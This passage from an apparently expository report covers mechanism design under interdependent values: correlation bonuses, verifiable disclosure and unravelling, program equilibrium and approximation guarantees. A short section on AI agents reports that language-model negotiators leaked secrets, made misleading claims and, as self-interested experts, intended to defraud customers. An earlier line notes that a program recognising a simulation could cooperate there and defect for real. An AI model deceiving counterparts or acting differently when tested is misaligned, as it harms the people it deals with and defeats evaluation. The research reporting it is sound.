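| 11 | 2.6% | 0.73 | 8.1 |
| 51 | 0.00016% | 0.00004 | 0.002 |

The total of the bonuses falls as the group grows, although more people receive one. McLean and Postlewaite prove this for agents whose signals are conditionally independent, meaning related only through the state. Informational size then shrinks exponentially with the number of agents, and the total goes to zero. The result requires that different states produce different patterns of signals, and that agents with different signals have different beliefs about what any other agent observed.

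McLean and Postlewaite's general mechanism is the VCG mechanism with everyone's values computed from the reported signals. As an earlier section showed, bidders can gain from misreporting in this mechanism. McLean and Postlewaite show that the gain is at most 2M(n − 1) times the shift that the misreport causes in the estimate, where n is the number of agents and M is the most that any outcome can be worth to anyone. If agents are informationally small, honesty is therefore nearly optimal even for an agent who knows the others' signals, so agents have little reason to spy on each other. Small bonuses then make honesty exactly optimal in the Bayesian sense. Because the bonuses are never negative, no honest agent regrets taking part.

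"Small" here means small relative to how much an agent's beliefs about others vary with its signal. If two signals lead to almost the same beliefs, a bonus does little to separate them, so the gain from lying must be even smaller for the bonus to deter it. A companion paper, *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms* (2015), obtains a similar result with a two-stage mechanism, as in the auction with the bet.

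### What one agent alone knows

An agent has an informational size of zero if the others' signals together reveal everything it knows about the state. For example, if three engineers have read the same gauge, any two can contradict the third. If every agent's informational size is zero, the VCG mechanism computed from reported signals is ex post incentive compatible without bonuses.

Bob is at the other extreme. He alone knows the condition of a house that is worth 11 to him if it is good and 10 if it is bad. Alice should get it if it is good, and no efficient mechanism exists. Suppose Alice hires a surveyor who reports honestly and is right 80% of the time. If Bob pays 10.5 to win, he gains 0.5 by lying in either condition. A reward of 0.17 for agreeing with the surveyor and a charge of 0.67 for disagreeing offset that gain. Bob's informational size is large because his report still determines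 who gets the house, but his gain from lying happens to be small.

An agent whose report can change the estimate a lot usually also has a lot to gain from misreporting. McLean and Postlewaite prove that bonuses can still make such an agent honest if its beliefs about the others' signals vary with its own, but the bonuses may have to be large. Adding agents does not help if none of them knows anything about the fact being reported, just as people who have never seen the house cannot check Bob's report on it.

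Bets cannot reveal what an agent knows if nobody else's signal is related to it. The same is true of the part of partly shared information that only one agent has. Suppose each bidder's common part is the sum of a regional trend, which both bidders have observed, and a local finding, which only that bidder has observed. Bets can reveal the trend, but a bidder has the same beliefs for all signals with the same trend, so the argument behind the 2001 theorem still applies among those signals. Correlation therefore removes the inefficiency only to the extent that the agents' information about one another's values overlaps. A later section discusses whether AI systems trained on similar data overlap in this way.

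### Signals that vary continuously

Bets are easier to design if each agent has only a few possible signals, because an agent then can't misreport its signal by just a small amount. Scott Johnson, John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1990 that efficiency is possible with finitely many signals, even when agents' private information affects one another's payoffs. Jehiel and Moldovanu's 2001 theorem concerns continuous signals, where an agent can shade its report slightly.

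Suppose each report implies a forecast of the rival's signal, and the bidder pays a penalty proportional to the square of the forecast's error. Shading the report by d then raises the average penalty in proportion to d², say by 100·d². In the earlier auction with v₁ = s₁ + 0.5·s₂, shading by d saves up to 0.5·d. The saving exceeds the added penalty when d is small enough, so the bidder still gains by shading slightly. But the most profitable shading is at most 0.0025, which gains the bidder at most about 0.0006, and a penalty ten times as large would cut that gain to a tenth.

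Miller, Johnson, Pratt and Zeckhauser studied the case of continuous, multidimensional signals in 2007. According to McLean and Postlewaite, the four economists' payments balance and make honesty optimal to within any small margin, for any decision rule that varies smoothly with the signals. Under a stronger condition on how beliefs vary with signals, honesty is exactly optimal. Both results may require large transfers.

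### Keeping the money in the group

Someone has to take the other side of the bets. If the two agents in the first example bet with each other, each pays the other 2 when their reports match and 8 when they differ. The payments cancel, so the bets give neither agent a reason to report honestly.

A third agent could take the other side of the bet. Its report would not affect the bet, so it would have no reason to lie. But it may be able to use its signal to predict the outcome. If the first two agents' signals match more often when there is oil, a third agent whose survey points to oil expects to lose money and will refuse to take part.

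Kosenok and Severinov show when a group can avoid both problems. Their first condition is Crémer and McLean's. The second, identifiability, requires that for any pattern of reports that honesty would not produce, at least one agent has a report for which that agent's lying alone could not explain the pattern. The mechanism can then pay the fines to agents cleared in this way. If both conditions hold, the group can carry out any decision rule with a non-negative expected surplus while keeping payments balanced and participation voluntary, and it can divide the surplus in any way. If either condition fails, efficiency is impossible for some payoffs.

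Identifiability holds for almost all distributions if there are at least three agents and no agent has more possible signals than there are combinations of the others' signals. With exactly three agents, at least one must also have three or more possible signals. If all three have only two, identifiability holds for about 88% of distributions. It always fails with two agents who have the same number of possible signals, but McAfee and Reny give conditions under which two bargainers can still reach an efficient deal.

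Kosenok and Severinov apply their result to two buyers, each with a high or low value, and two sellers, each with a high or low cost. If these values and costs are independent, efficient trade without a subsidy can be impossible. It becomes possible if the probability of the combination with the largest gains from trade rises by any amount, however small, and the probability of the combination with the smallest gains falls by the same amount. As that amount shrinks to zero, the payments must grow without limit, because bounded payments would approach a set of payments that worked under independence, and none exists.

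## Does it help if agents can prove what they know?

Evidence can help a great deal, because the impossibility results assume that an agent can claim any signal. If an agent with one signal cannot produce the evidence that goes with another signal, a mechanism has fewer lies to deter.

In the earlier example, the house is worth 11 to Bob in good condition and 10 in bad. Alice should get it only if it is good, but no payments can induce Bob to always report the condition truthfully if the house is allocated this way. If a surveyor's report lets him prove the condition, the seller can offer him the house for 5 on condition that he proves it is bad, and otherwise sell it to Alice. Bob wants the house at that price in either condition, but he can prove that it is bad only when it is bad, so the house always goes to the right person even though single crossing still fails.

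### Why silence gives bad news away

Agents will often prove what they know without being required to. In the earlier lemons example, an asset of quality q, between 0 and 1, is worth q to its seller and 1.5q to a buyer, and no price leads to trade. Suppose sellers can prove q for free, and buyers compete, so they pay what they expect an asset to be worth to them.

1. The seller of the best asset can prove its quality and get 1.5. If everyone kept quiet, a seller could get at most 0.75, the value of an average asset to a buyer. Every seller with q above 0.5 therefore does better with proof.
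2. Silence now means that q is below 0.5. The average silent asset is worth at most 0.375 to a buyer, so sellers with q above 0.25 also prove their quality.
3. Each further round halves the range, until silence means the worst possible quality.

Every asset then changes hands. Economists call this argument unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a box that holds up to 100 apples. If a seller who cannot lie says that there are at least six, there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". In this example, a law that requires disclosure therefore adds nothing to a law against lying.

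Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman withholds nothing that matters. In another equilibrium, the buyer ignores whatever the salesman shows. Milgrom excludes it by requiring buyers to act on the evidence they are shown.

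Unravelling can also make Maskin's auction with private and common parts efficient. A bidder wants its rival to think its common part is low, because the rival then bids less. So the bidder with the lowest common part proves it first, and rivals come to take silence as a sign of a high one. Once the common parts are known, a second-price auction is efficient, as it was when bets revealed them.

The argument needs four things:

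- Everyone knows that the other side has the information.
- Proof is cheap.
- The proof covers every part of the information that matters.
- Disclosure does no harm elsewhere.

If proof costs 0.1 in the lemons example, sellers with q below 0.2 don't prove their quality, because selling would gain them less than the proof costs, and their assets stay unsold. These lost trades are worth only 4% of the possible gains, but the other sellers' proofs cost another 32%.

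Grossman shows that a warranty can sometimes replace an expensive proof. Suppose a car is worth 10 if it runs and 4 if it breaks down, and only the seller knows whether the chance of a breakdown is 10% or 50%. With a warranty that pays 6 after a breakdown, any buyer will pay 10 without knowing the quality. The seller keeps 9.4 on average if the car is reliable and 7 if it isn't. If someone offers a car for 8 without a warranty, it must be the unreliable one, since the other seller could have earned 9.4. The buyer refuses because that car is worth only 7 on average, so both sellers offer the warranty. Like a royalty, a warranty depends on a result that everyone can check, and it works only if buyers can't cause breakdowns by careless driving.

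Proof does not help if it covers the wrong fact. For example, a bidder in Maskin's auction who can prove only the sum of its private and common parts cannot show whether its signal is (4, 2) or (2, 4). Milgrom finds that if a buyer has time to look at only a few facts, the seller shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown.

Everyone must also be able to tell which way an agent would want to mislead. Suppose Bob's price were 10.5 instead of 5. He would want the house only if it was good, so in each condition he would want the seller to believe the opposite. If the seller took silence to mean "good", Bob would keep quiet about a bad house, and vice versa. Jeanne Hagenbach, Frédéric Koessler and Eduardo Perez-Richet proved in 2014 that full disclosure is guaranteed when no agent's incentives to mislead form a cycle like this.

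### When a silent agent may know nothing

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would change the share price but not the earnings. His explanation is that investors don't know whether a silent manager has any news. A manager without news cannot prove that he has none, so investors cannot tell him apart from one who is hiding bad news.

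Suppose a firm's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the manager learns it with probability 1 − u. An informed manager stays silent if the value is below what investors would pay for the firm after hearing nothing. Smith's equilibrium condition in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* implies that this threshold is √u / (1 + √u). Informed managers therefore hide the worst 9% of outcomes when u is 1%, and the worst 24% when u is 10%.

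Hiding bad news from investors mainly moves money between people, but in the lemons example it can block trade. A seller who does not know q will not sell for less than 0.5. Suppose 10% of sellers do not know q, and buyers offer 0.5 for assets without proof. Informed sellers with q below 1/3 will also take that price, because they would get less by proving q. They make up 30% of all sellers, and their assets have an average quality of 1/6. The assets sold without proof then have an average quality of 0.25 and are worth only 0.375 to a buyer. No buyer will offer 0.5 for them, so the uninformed sellers keep their assets and 10% of the possible gains from trade are lost.

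Sellers' ignorance causes less inefficiency here when more of them are uninformed. If at least a quarter are uninformed, buyers can afford to pay 0.5 or more for an asset without proof of its value, and every asset sells. The owners of the worst assets then get more than their assets are worth.

### When the other side can use the facts

Proof can also weaken the discloser's position. In the lemons example, competition between buyers gave sellers the gains from trade. If a single buyer made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, a seller who proved a quality of 0.8 would be offered 0.8 and gain nothing. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where the informed party would rather not reveal everything it knows, for example because the other side would then take the whole surplus. In these cases, the informed party can do as well by choosing what to disclose as it could by committing to a disclosure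 policy in advance. But in some equilibria, it does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

The harm can also come from outside the deal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Say the territory is worth 1 to each, and a war would cost each 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Only country 2 knows which it is, and country 1 considers the two equally likely.

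Country 1 proposes a split to country 2, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong country 2 accepts only if it gets at least 0.5, which is what it expects from fighting, and a weak one accepts 0.2. If country 1 offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 for certain. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak and expects 0.3 from war when country 2 is strong, which averages 0.55. So it offers 0.2, and they go to war half the time.

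A strong country 2 could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Suppose country 1 would then attack that point, reducing country 2's payoff by 0.15. Letting in inspectors would leave country 2 with 0.35, so it prefers to fight and get 0.5.

If the inspectors could learn the army's strength and nothing else, country 2 could safely admit them. But sometimes revealing the relevant fact is itself dangerous. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), describes a village at the foot of a mountain whose warriors are stronger the higher they camp. An attacker wants to land its paratroopers near the warriors, and the village wants them to land as high up as possible. If the village proved that its warriors were weak, the attacker would know they were camped low and would land closer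 to the village. In the paper's equilibrium, villages with strength below 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 therefore don't reveal it. The attacker offers them nothing and they fight, which happens in 62% of cases.

### Disclosing only if the other side commits

The two countries could avoid war if country 2 could make its disclosure conditional. Suppose it admits inspectors only if country 1 has already committed to leave the weak point alone and to offer 0.55 to a strong opponent and 0.25 to a weak one. Each type of country 2 gains 0.05, and country 1 gets 0.6 on average instead of 0.55.

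DiGiovanni and Clifton build on the idea of program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Tennenholtz lets the players submit programs that can read each other's source code. If both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect", they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program.

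DiGiovanni and Clifton add private information. Each player learns its signal and submits a device that reads the other players' devices and determines two things: what the player does and to whom it discloses its signal. Disclosure is verifiable, so a player can withhold its signal but not fake one. Their theorem states that payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if they are:

- *Feasible*: some joint plan, which may depend on everyone's true signals and on a shared random draw, produces them.
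- *Interim individually rational*: for each player, the others have a punishment that makes refusing the plan unattractive. Whatever its signal, the player must expect at least as much from the plan as from its best response to the punishment, without knowing the others' signals.

The proof constructs devices that, if they all match, disclose their players' signals to one another and carry out the plan. If one player submits a different device, the others disclose signals only among themselves and carry out the punishment. That player learns nothing about the others' signals, so the second condition guarantees that it does not gain from deviating.

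The list does not include incentive compatibility. Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for devices that cannot disclose signals, and it also required the payoffs to be incentive compatible. The impossibility theorems of Jehiel and Moldovanu and of Myerson and Satterthwaite both depend on that requirement, so neither applies once devices can verify signals.

In the earlier example, the buyer values the asset at b + 0.5s and the seller values it at s + 0.5b. With unverifiable reports and no subsidy, they could achieve at most half the gains from trade. With conditional disclosure, both reveal their signals and trade whenever b is above s, at a price halfway between their true values. Each gains 0.25·(b − s), and if either doesn't take part, there is no trade. The buyer would like to understate b but cannot, so they achieve all the gains.

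The theorem shows which outcomes are possible, but not which will occur. In this example, never trading is also an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when programs can read one another, provided players may submit programs that ignore their opponents. There are also many efficient equilibria, because the buyer and seller could trade at any price between their two values. If the buyer's device accepts only a low price and the seller's only a high one, the devices don't match and there may be no trade.

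### What the programs must be able to see

Devices that cooperate only with an exact match can fail when two developers write different code with the same intentions. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also design a program that checks what the other programs would do. It adapts Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise does what its opponent would do against it. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

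In the version with private information, the program discloses its information and cooperates if the others would too. A shared random signal makes all copies stop simulating at the same point. This leaves a small weakness, because the program sometimes cooperates without simulating the others, and a player who deviates can then gain. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this gain is at most ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) times the highest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

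DiGiovanni and Clifton write that neither human institutions nor AI systems of the time had the transparency and commitment ability that this requires. The obstacles include:

- A player must show that the code it has shared is the code that will act.
- Shared code may give away the private information before the other side has committed to anything.
- The commitments of a neural network may be implicit in its parameters, so independently trained agents may not be able to read one another's.
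- A program must not be able to tell whether it is in a simulation, since it could then cooperate there and defect in the real interaction.

For the second problem, they suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from the code for private information, or placing copies of the agents in a secure box. The copies could read one another in full but report only what the devices agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out more, the box would delete its contents.

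With interdependent values, the facts that matter are often about the world, such as how much oil a field holds. Reading an agent's code can show what the agent will do with a survey of the field, but not whether the survey is genuine. The theorem assumes that all disclosures are verifiable, so it doesn't address this problem.

### Disclosure between AI agents

*NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies a similar box to the sale of an invention. An inventor has to describe an idea to show what it is worth, but an investor who has heard the description may no longer need to pay for it. In the paper's model, AI agents negotiate for both sides inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed, tamper-resistant part of a computer. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains that the inventor can safely tell its agent to disclose everything, because the investor receives the result only if they make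 a deal.

In the *NDAI Agreements* model, disclosure is full and the transfer is efficient as long as the invention is worth no more than the hardware can fully protect. Above that value, partial disclosure still does better than none. If the agents make mistakes, spending caps and minimum terms for acceptance preserve most of the gains.

Conditional disclosure also requires agents that can keep a secret, because the punishment in DiGiovanni and Clifton's proof works only if the player who deviates doesn't learn the others' private information. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark of negotiations between language models, agents leaked private information even when their instructions listed what to withhold and the penalties for revealing it. Many of the leaks were partial, but a partial leak may be enough for an opponent.

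More shared information seems to prevent some failures. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) had language models bargain with full, coarse or very little information about each other. Some agents made misleading claims. The experiment's safeguards blocked 13 attempted trades, 8 when agents had the least information, 5 when they had coarse information and none when they had full information.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies markets where experts know which treatment a customer needs and the customer does not. In repeated dealings, self-interested AI experts consistently intended to defraud customers, and the markets reached about 31% efficiency on average. Efficiency rose to 88% when prompts told agents to value efficiency and to 83% when prompts told them to dislike unequal outcomes. Considerate experts generally lost a lot of money, except when they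 disliked inequality and customers could verify the treatment.

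## How much of the best outcome can be guaranteed?

If Bob alone knows the condition of the house and cannot prove it, no truthful mechanism always gives the house to the person who values it most. The seller can still ask how close to the best outcome a mechanism is sure to come. Computer scientists measure this with the approximation ratio, which is the best achievable value divided by the value the mechanism achieves, in the worst case over all signals. A ratio of 1 means full efficiency, and a ratio of 2 means the mechanism always achieves at least half of the best value. If the mechanism uses lotteries, its value is averaged over the random draws but not over the signals, so the guarantee does not depend on anyone's beliefs about the signals.

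Suppose again that the house is worth 100 to Alice and 11 to Bob if it is in good condition, and 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob if it is in bad condition. A coin toss achieves an average value of 55.5 if the house is good and 5.5 if it is bad, so it guarantees 55% of the best value. The most that any truthful mechanism can guarantee is 55.3%, by giving Bob the house 50.3% of the time in either condition. Without lotteries, the most is 11%, which the seller guarantees by always choosing Bob.

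### What truthfulness requires

Both limits follow from the truthfulness condition in the house example, which requires that a bidder's chance of winning never fall as its own value rises while the other signals stay fixed. Tim Roughgarden and Inbal Talgam-Cohen established this condition in 2016 for values that rise with each signal, and Loiseau and colleagues extended it to all values.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a bidder's value is v under one signal and v′ under another. After the first report it wins with probability x and pays p on average, and after the second it wins with probability x′ and pays p′. Honesty is best under both signals only if

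x·v − p ≥ x′·v − p′ and x′·v′ − p′ ≥ x·v′ − p.

Adding the two inequalities gives (x′ − x)·(v′ − v) ≥ 0, so the higher value must come with at least as high a chance of winning.

The condition is sufficient because a bidder gains nothing by misreporting if it is charged for each increase in its chance of winning at the value where the increase occurs. For example, if a bidder wins a quarter of the time when it reports a value of 10 and three-quarters of the time when it reports 20, it pays ¼·10 = 2.5 on average for reporting 10 and 2.5 + ½·20 = 12.5 for reporting 20. A bidder with a value of 10 breaks even by reporting 10 and would lose 5 by reporting 20, while a bidder with a value of 20 gains 2.5 either way. The threshold price in the generalized Vickrey auction is the special case where the chance jumps from 0 to 1.

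The designer can therefore ignore payments and consider only rules under which each bidder's chance of winning never falls as their own value rises. In the house example, Bob's chance of winning must be at least as high when the house is good as when it is bad.

### If values can take any form

Without restrictions on how values depend on signals, a mechanism that uses no lotteries may be unable to guarantee any positive fraction of the best possible value. Eden and colleagues showed this in 2018 with two bidders, A and B, of whom only A has a signal. If the signal is low, the object is worth 1 to A and 0 to B. If it is high, the object is worth 2 to A and 1,000 to B. If A loses when the signal is low, the mechanism achieves none of the available value. If A wins when the signal is low, A must also win when it is high, and the mechanism then achieves 2 out of 1,000. Replacing 1,000 with a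 larger number makes this fraction as small as you like.

Choosing the winner at random from n bidders always secures at least 1/n of the best value, and in some cases no mechanism can guarantee more. Suppose three firms bid for a site that is worth about 1 to a firm if both rivals' surveys are good, and almost nothing otherwise. A good survey of its own raises a firm's value by a tiny amount. If all three surveys are good, at least one firm wins no more than a third of the time. If that firm's survey were bad instead, the site would be worth slightly less to it, so its chance of winning could not be higher. The site would then be worth almost nothing to the other two firms, because both need that survey to be good, so the mechanism would achieve no more than about a third of the best value. Knowing the probability of each combination of surveys does not help the designer here.

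### Almost single crossing

Eden and colleagues therefore looked for valuations that only slightly violate single crossing. Under their condition, *c*-single-crossing, a bidder's signal raises any rival's value at most c times as fast as it raises the bidder's own:

c · ∂vᵢ/∂sᵢ ≥ ∂vⱼ/∂sᵢ for every rival j.

Exact single crossing is the case c = 1. The two wildcatters with values of 2s − 1 and 3s − 2 satisfy the condition with c = 1.5, and the two retail chains in the 2018 paper satisfy it with c = 1.18.

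With two bidders, a mechanism without lotteries can guarantee 1/c of the best value, but no more. For the wildcatters, always giving the rights to wildcatter 1 achieves this guarantee. It yields 75% of the best value if there are 2 units of oil, and the share falls towards two-thirds as the quantity grows. The same bound holds for any number of bidders if each has two possible signals, but it fails with three bidders if one of them has three possible signals.

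For n bidders, the 2018 paper's mechanism adds the bidders one at a time and revises a tentative list of winners so that no bidder's chance of winning falls as its signal rises. It guarantees 1/((n − 1)·c) of the best outcome, which is a sixth for five bidders and c = 1.5. Adding the bidders in random order raises the guarantee to 1/(2c), which is a third for c = 1.5 and doesn't depend on the number of bidders. This result requires a further condition, which turned out to be more useful than single crossing.

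### When good news has diminishing returns

The site example is so hard because no survey is worth anything without the others. Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, consider the opposite case. A valuation is *submodular over signals* if a rise in one signal adds no more to the value when the other signals are high than when they are low. Writing s for the other signals and t for a set of other signals that are all at least as high, the condition is

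v(sⱼ + δ, s) − v(sⱼ, s) ≥ v(sⱼ + δ, t) − v(sⱼ, t).

Any sum of separate functions of each signal qualifies, including the linear examples in this report. The value p₁ + c₁·c₂ does not qualify, because a change in c₁ has a larger effect on it when c₂ is high.

This condition doesn't help mechanisms without lotteries, since the example with values of 2 and 1,000 satisfies it. With lotteries, Eden and colleagues' random-sampling auction guarantees a quarter of the best value for any number of bidders:

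1. All bidders report their signals.
2. The auctioneer tosses a coin for each bidder. Heads makes the bidder a possible winner, and tails makes it a certain loser.
3. The auctioneer estimates each possible winner's value from its own signal and the certain losers' signals, and sets the signals of the other possible winners to their lowest level.
4. The possible winner with the highest estimate gets the object and pays its value at the lowest signal with which it would still have won.

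A bidder who is certain to lose gains nothing by lying. If a bidder could win, its report is used only to estimate its own value, so the report cannot make a rival look stronger or weaker, and a higher signal can only help the bidder win. Honest reporting is therefore best even for a bidder who has seen the coin tosses.

The guarantee is a quarter because the bidder with the highest value is a possible winner half the time, and when it is, its estimate is on average at least half of its true value. The bound on the estimate can be shown by splitting the other bidders into any two groups. The coins are equally likely to make either group the certain losers, so the estimate is equally likely to count only the first group's good news or only the second's. Because good news adds most when other news is bad, these two possible estimates add up to at least the true value, and their average is at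 least half of it.

In the house example, the auction works out like this:

| Possible winners | Winner and value if the house is good | Winner and value if the house is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | Bob, 11 | Bob, 10 |
| Alice only | Alice, 100 | Alice, 1 |
| Bob only | Bob, 11 | Bob, 10 |
| Nobody | No sale, 0 | No sale, 0 |
| **Average** | 30.5 (31% of the best) | 5.25 (53% of the best) |

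A coin toss between Alice and Bob guarantees more than the random-sampling auction does. A random choice among n bidders guarantees only 1/n of the best outcome, so the auction guarantees more only when there are more than four bidders.

### Between 30% and 50%

No truthful mechanism can guarantee more than half of the best value for all submodular valuations. Suppose that when one bidder's signal improves, its own value rises from 1 to just over 1 and another bidder's rises from 0 to a huge number. To get more than half of the best value when the signal is low, the mechanism must let the first bidder win more than half the time. Because it is truthful, it must also do so when the signal is high, so the second bidder wins less than half the time and the mechanism loses more than half of a huge value.

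*Better Approximation for Interdependent SOS Valuations* (Lu, Sun and Zhou, 2022) raised the lower end of this range from 25% to 30.2%, a ratio of 3.315. Random sampling does best when the two highest values are close, so the paper added a second mechanism that does best when they are far apart. In the second mechanism, a bidder's chance of winning is half the share of the best value that would be lost without that bidder and its good news. In the house example, if the house is good, the best value would fall from 100 to 11 without Alice, and to 1 without Bob and his news. Alice therefore wins 44.5% of the time and Bob 49.5%. Submodularity ensures that these probabilities never add up to more than one.

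Lu and colleagues use the second mechanism 21% of the time. Otherwise they use random sampling, with a slightly biased coin that rules each bidder out of winning 54% of the time.

The best guarantee is exactly half in two cases. With two bidders, a coin toss achieves it. If each bidder has only two possible signals, such as "oil" and "no oil", *Auctions with Interdependence and SOS* (Amer and Talgam-Cohen, 2021) shows how to construct a mechanism that achieves it for any number of bidders. Each bidder has either no chance of winning or a chance of ½. For each combination of signals, the mechanism tosses a coin between two bidders with high signals whose values add up to at least the highest value. If there is no such pair, it gives the bidder with the highest value a chance of ½. A bidder who has a chance of ½ with a low signal also keeps it if only their signal changes to high, so bidders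 have no reason to lie. In the house example, Bob has a chance of ½ in either condition and Alice has one only if the house is good.

A worst-case ratio is a crude way to compare mechanisms. In Maskin's auction with private and common parts, giving the object to the bidder with the higher p + c guarantees half of the best value. The worst case occurs when the two sums are equal, one entirely private and the other entirely common. A coin toss also guarantees half. But when the parts are uniformly distributed, the p + c rule achieves most of the possible improvement over a random choice, as shown earlier, while the coin toss achieves none. A designer who knows roughly how signals are distributed will usually prefer the second-best mechanism to the one with the best guarantee.

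### More objects and more private information

Most of these results assume that each bidder's signal is a single number, but two of them extend to richer information.

The first concerns auctions of several objects, where a bidder may have a separate signal for every bundle. Eden and colleagues proved in 2019 that an auction can still achieve a quarter of the best value if values are separable, meaning that a bidder's value for a bundle is a function of its own signal plus a submodular function of the others' signals. The auctioneer again divides the bidders by coin toss, finds the allocation with the highest total estimated value, and charges VCG payments based on the estimates. Each winner also pays the difference between what the others' signals actually add to its value and what the estimate included. The winner's utility is then the same as if the estimates were the true values, so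 the VCG argument applies. Without separability, the winner's own report would affect the extra payment.

This does not contradict the 2001 theorem, which rules out full efficiency but not a fixed share of the best outcome. The ex post impossibility does not apply here, because the seller can keep objects and the bidders care only about what they get themselves.

If values are not separable, Eden and colleagues' guarantee for several objects requires one-dimensional signals and shrinks as the number of possible signals grows. With k possible signals per bidder, the guarantee is 1/(k + 3) of the best outcome, or about 1% for 100 signals. If a bidder's own signal also has diminishing returns, the guarantee is 1/(2·log₂k + 4), or about 6% for 100 signals.

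The second extension covers valuation functions that the auctioneer does not know. All the mechanisms so far use these functions, but an oil company's production cost, which determines how much profit it would make from given survey results, is usually as private as its survey. With contingent bids, the auctioneer does not need to know the functions, but the bidders still need to know each other's. If nobody else knows a bidder's function, then even when single crossing holds exactly, no mechanism can guarantee more than 1/n of the best outcome, which choosing a winner at random already guarantees.

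Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations*, prove that an auction can still guarantee a fixed share of the best outcome under submodularity, however many bidders there are. The best earlier guarantee shrank as the number of bidders grew. Their result covers Maskin's bidders, whose two numbers make full efficiency impossible. A bidder's common part can be treated as its signal, and its private part as a feature of its valuation function.

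The simplest mechanism of this kind, from earlier work by some of the same researchers, applies when at most one other bidder's signal could lower the highest value. It gives a bidder a ½ chance of getting the item if its value exceeds what every rival's value would be under the worst signal the bidder could have had. Bob passes this test in either condition, because the house might have been worth only 1 to Alice. Alice passes it only if the house is good. A bidder's information affects its chance only through its own value, so it gains nothing by misreporting how that value arises.

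Bidders may also arrive one at a time, in random order, and need an immediate answer. In the classic version of this problem, with independent values and one object, the best possible guarantee is 1/e, or 37%, of the best value in hindsight. Mauras, Mohan and Reiffenhäuser showed in 2024 that with interdependent values, an algorithm can guarantee 1/(2e), or 18%, if bidders report honestly, and a truthful mechanism can guarantee 9%. Feldman, Mauras and colleagues (2025), in *Online Combinatorial Allocation with Interdependent Values*, obtained the same 18% and 9% for several objects. Their truthful mechanism requires separable values and bidders who each want only one object and have a one-dimensional signal.

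### Finding the best mechanism for given valuations

The guarantees above hold for whole classes of valuations. A designer who knows the actual valuation functions could instead compute the mechanism with the best ratio for those functions. Loiseau and colleagues study how hard this is, and allow a signal to raise one bidder's value and lower another's.

If lotteries are allowed, the time needed to find the best mechanism grows only polynomially with the size of the table that lists every bidder's value for each combination of signals. Without lotteries, the problem is easy for two bidders, or if each bidder has two possible signals. With four bidders it is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. For any fixed factor, however large, it is NP-hard even to distinguish cases where a mechanism without lotteries can be fully efficient from cases where no such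 mechanism comes within that factor of efficiency.

The size of the table is a second obstacle, since ten bidders with ten possible signals each produce ten billion combinations. Loiseau and colleagues prove that computing who should win at one combination can require looking up a number of values proportional to that total. The random-sampling auction avoids this because it needs only one estimate for each possible winner, but its guarantee is not tailored to the valuations.

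### When the aim is to minimise cost

Lotteries are much less useful when the aim is to give a job to whoever can do it most cheaply. Suppose Alice and Bob are now contractors bidding to renovate the house. Alice would repair it, at a cost of 1 if the house is good and 100 if it is bad. Bob would rebuild it, at a cost of 9 if it is good and 10 if it is bad. Only Bob knows the house's condition. The job should go to Alice if the house is good and to Bob if it is bad.

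Truthfulness now requires that a contractor's chance of getting the job never fall as its cost falls, so Bob must be at least as likely to get it when the house is good as when it is not. The best truthful mechanism gives him the job 53% of the time in either condition. In the worst case, the average cost is then 5.2 times the lowest possible cost, compared with a ratio of 1.8 when Alice and Bob were buying the house.

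The ratio has no upper limit. If Alice's costs were 1 and 10,000 and Bob's were 99 and 100, the best mechanism would cost about 50 times the minimum. Choosing the right person half the time secures at least half of the highest possible value, but it doesn't give a similar guarantee when the aim is a low cost, because choosing the wrong person can cost any multiple of the minimum. Loiseau and colleagues conclude that the methods behind the guarantees for auctions mostly don't carry over to procurement.

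### What the seller earns

A mechanism can secure most of the value and still leave the seller with little of it. In 2014, Shuchi Chawla, Hu Fu and Anna Karlin showed that if values satisfy single crossing and signals have diminishing returns, a mechanism that does well on total value can be used to build one that does well on revenue. Eden and colleagues extended this in 2018 to *c*-single-crossing, where the share of the best revenue falls at most in proportion to 1/c². Combined with random sampling, the same method guarantees a fixed share of the best revenue for a single object under submodularity alone. According to the 2019 paper, this was the first such result without any kind of single-crossing assumption.

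Myerson showed in 1981 that, under private values, a seller earns the most by comparing bidders' "virtual values", which are their values minus an allowance for the profit the seller must leave them so that they report their values truthfully. Later papers by Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, and by Yunan Li in 2017, give conditions under which a similar calculation works with interdependent values, and under which a seller who doesn't know the distribution of signals can come close to the best revenue.

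### One seller, one buyer and one price

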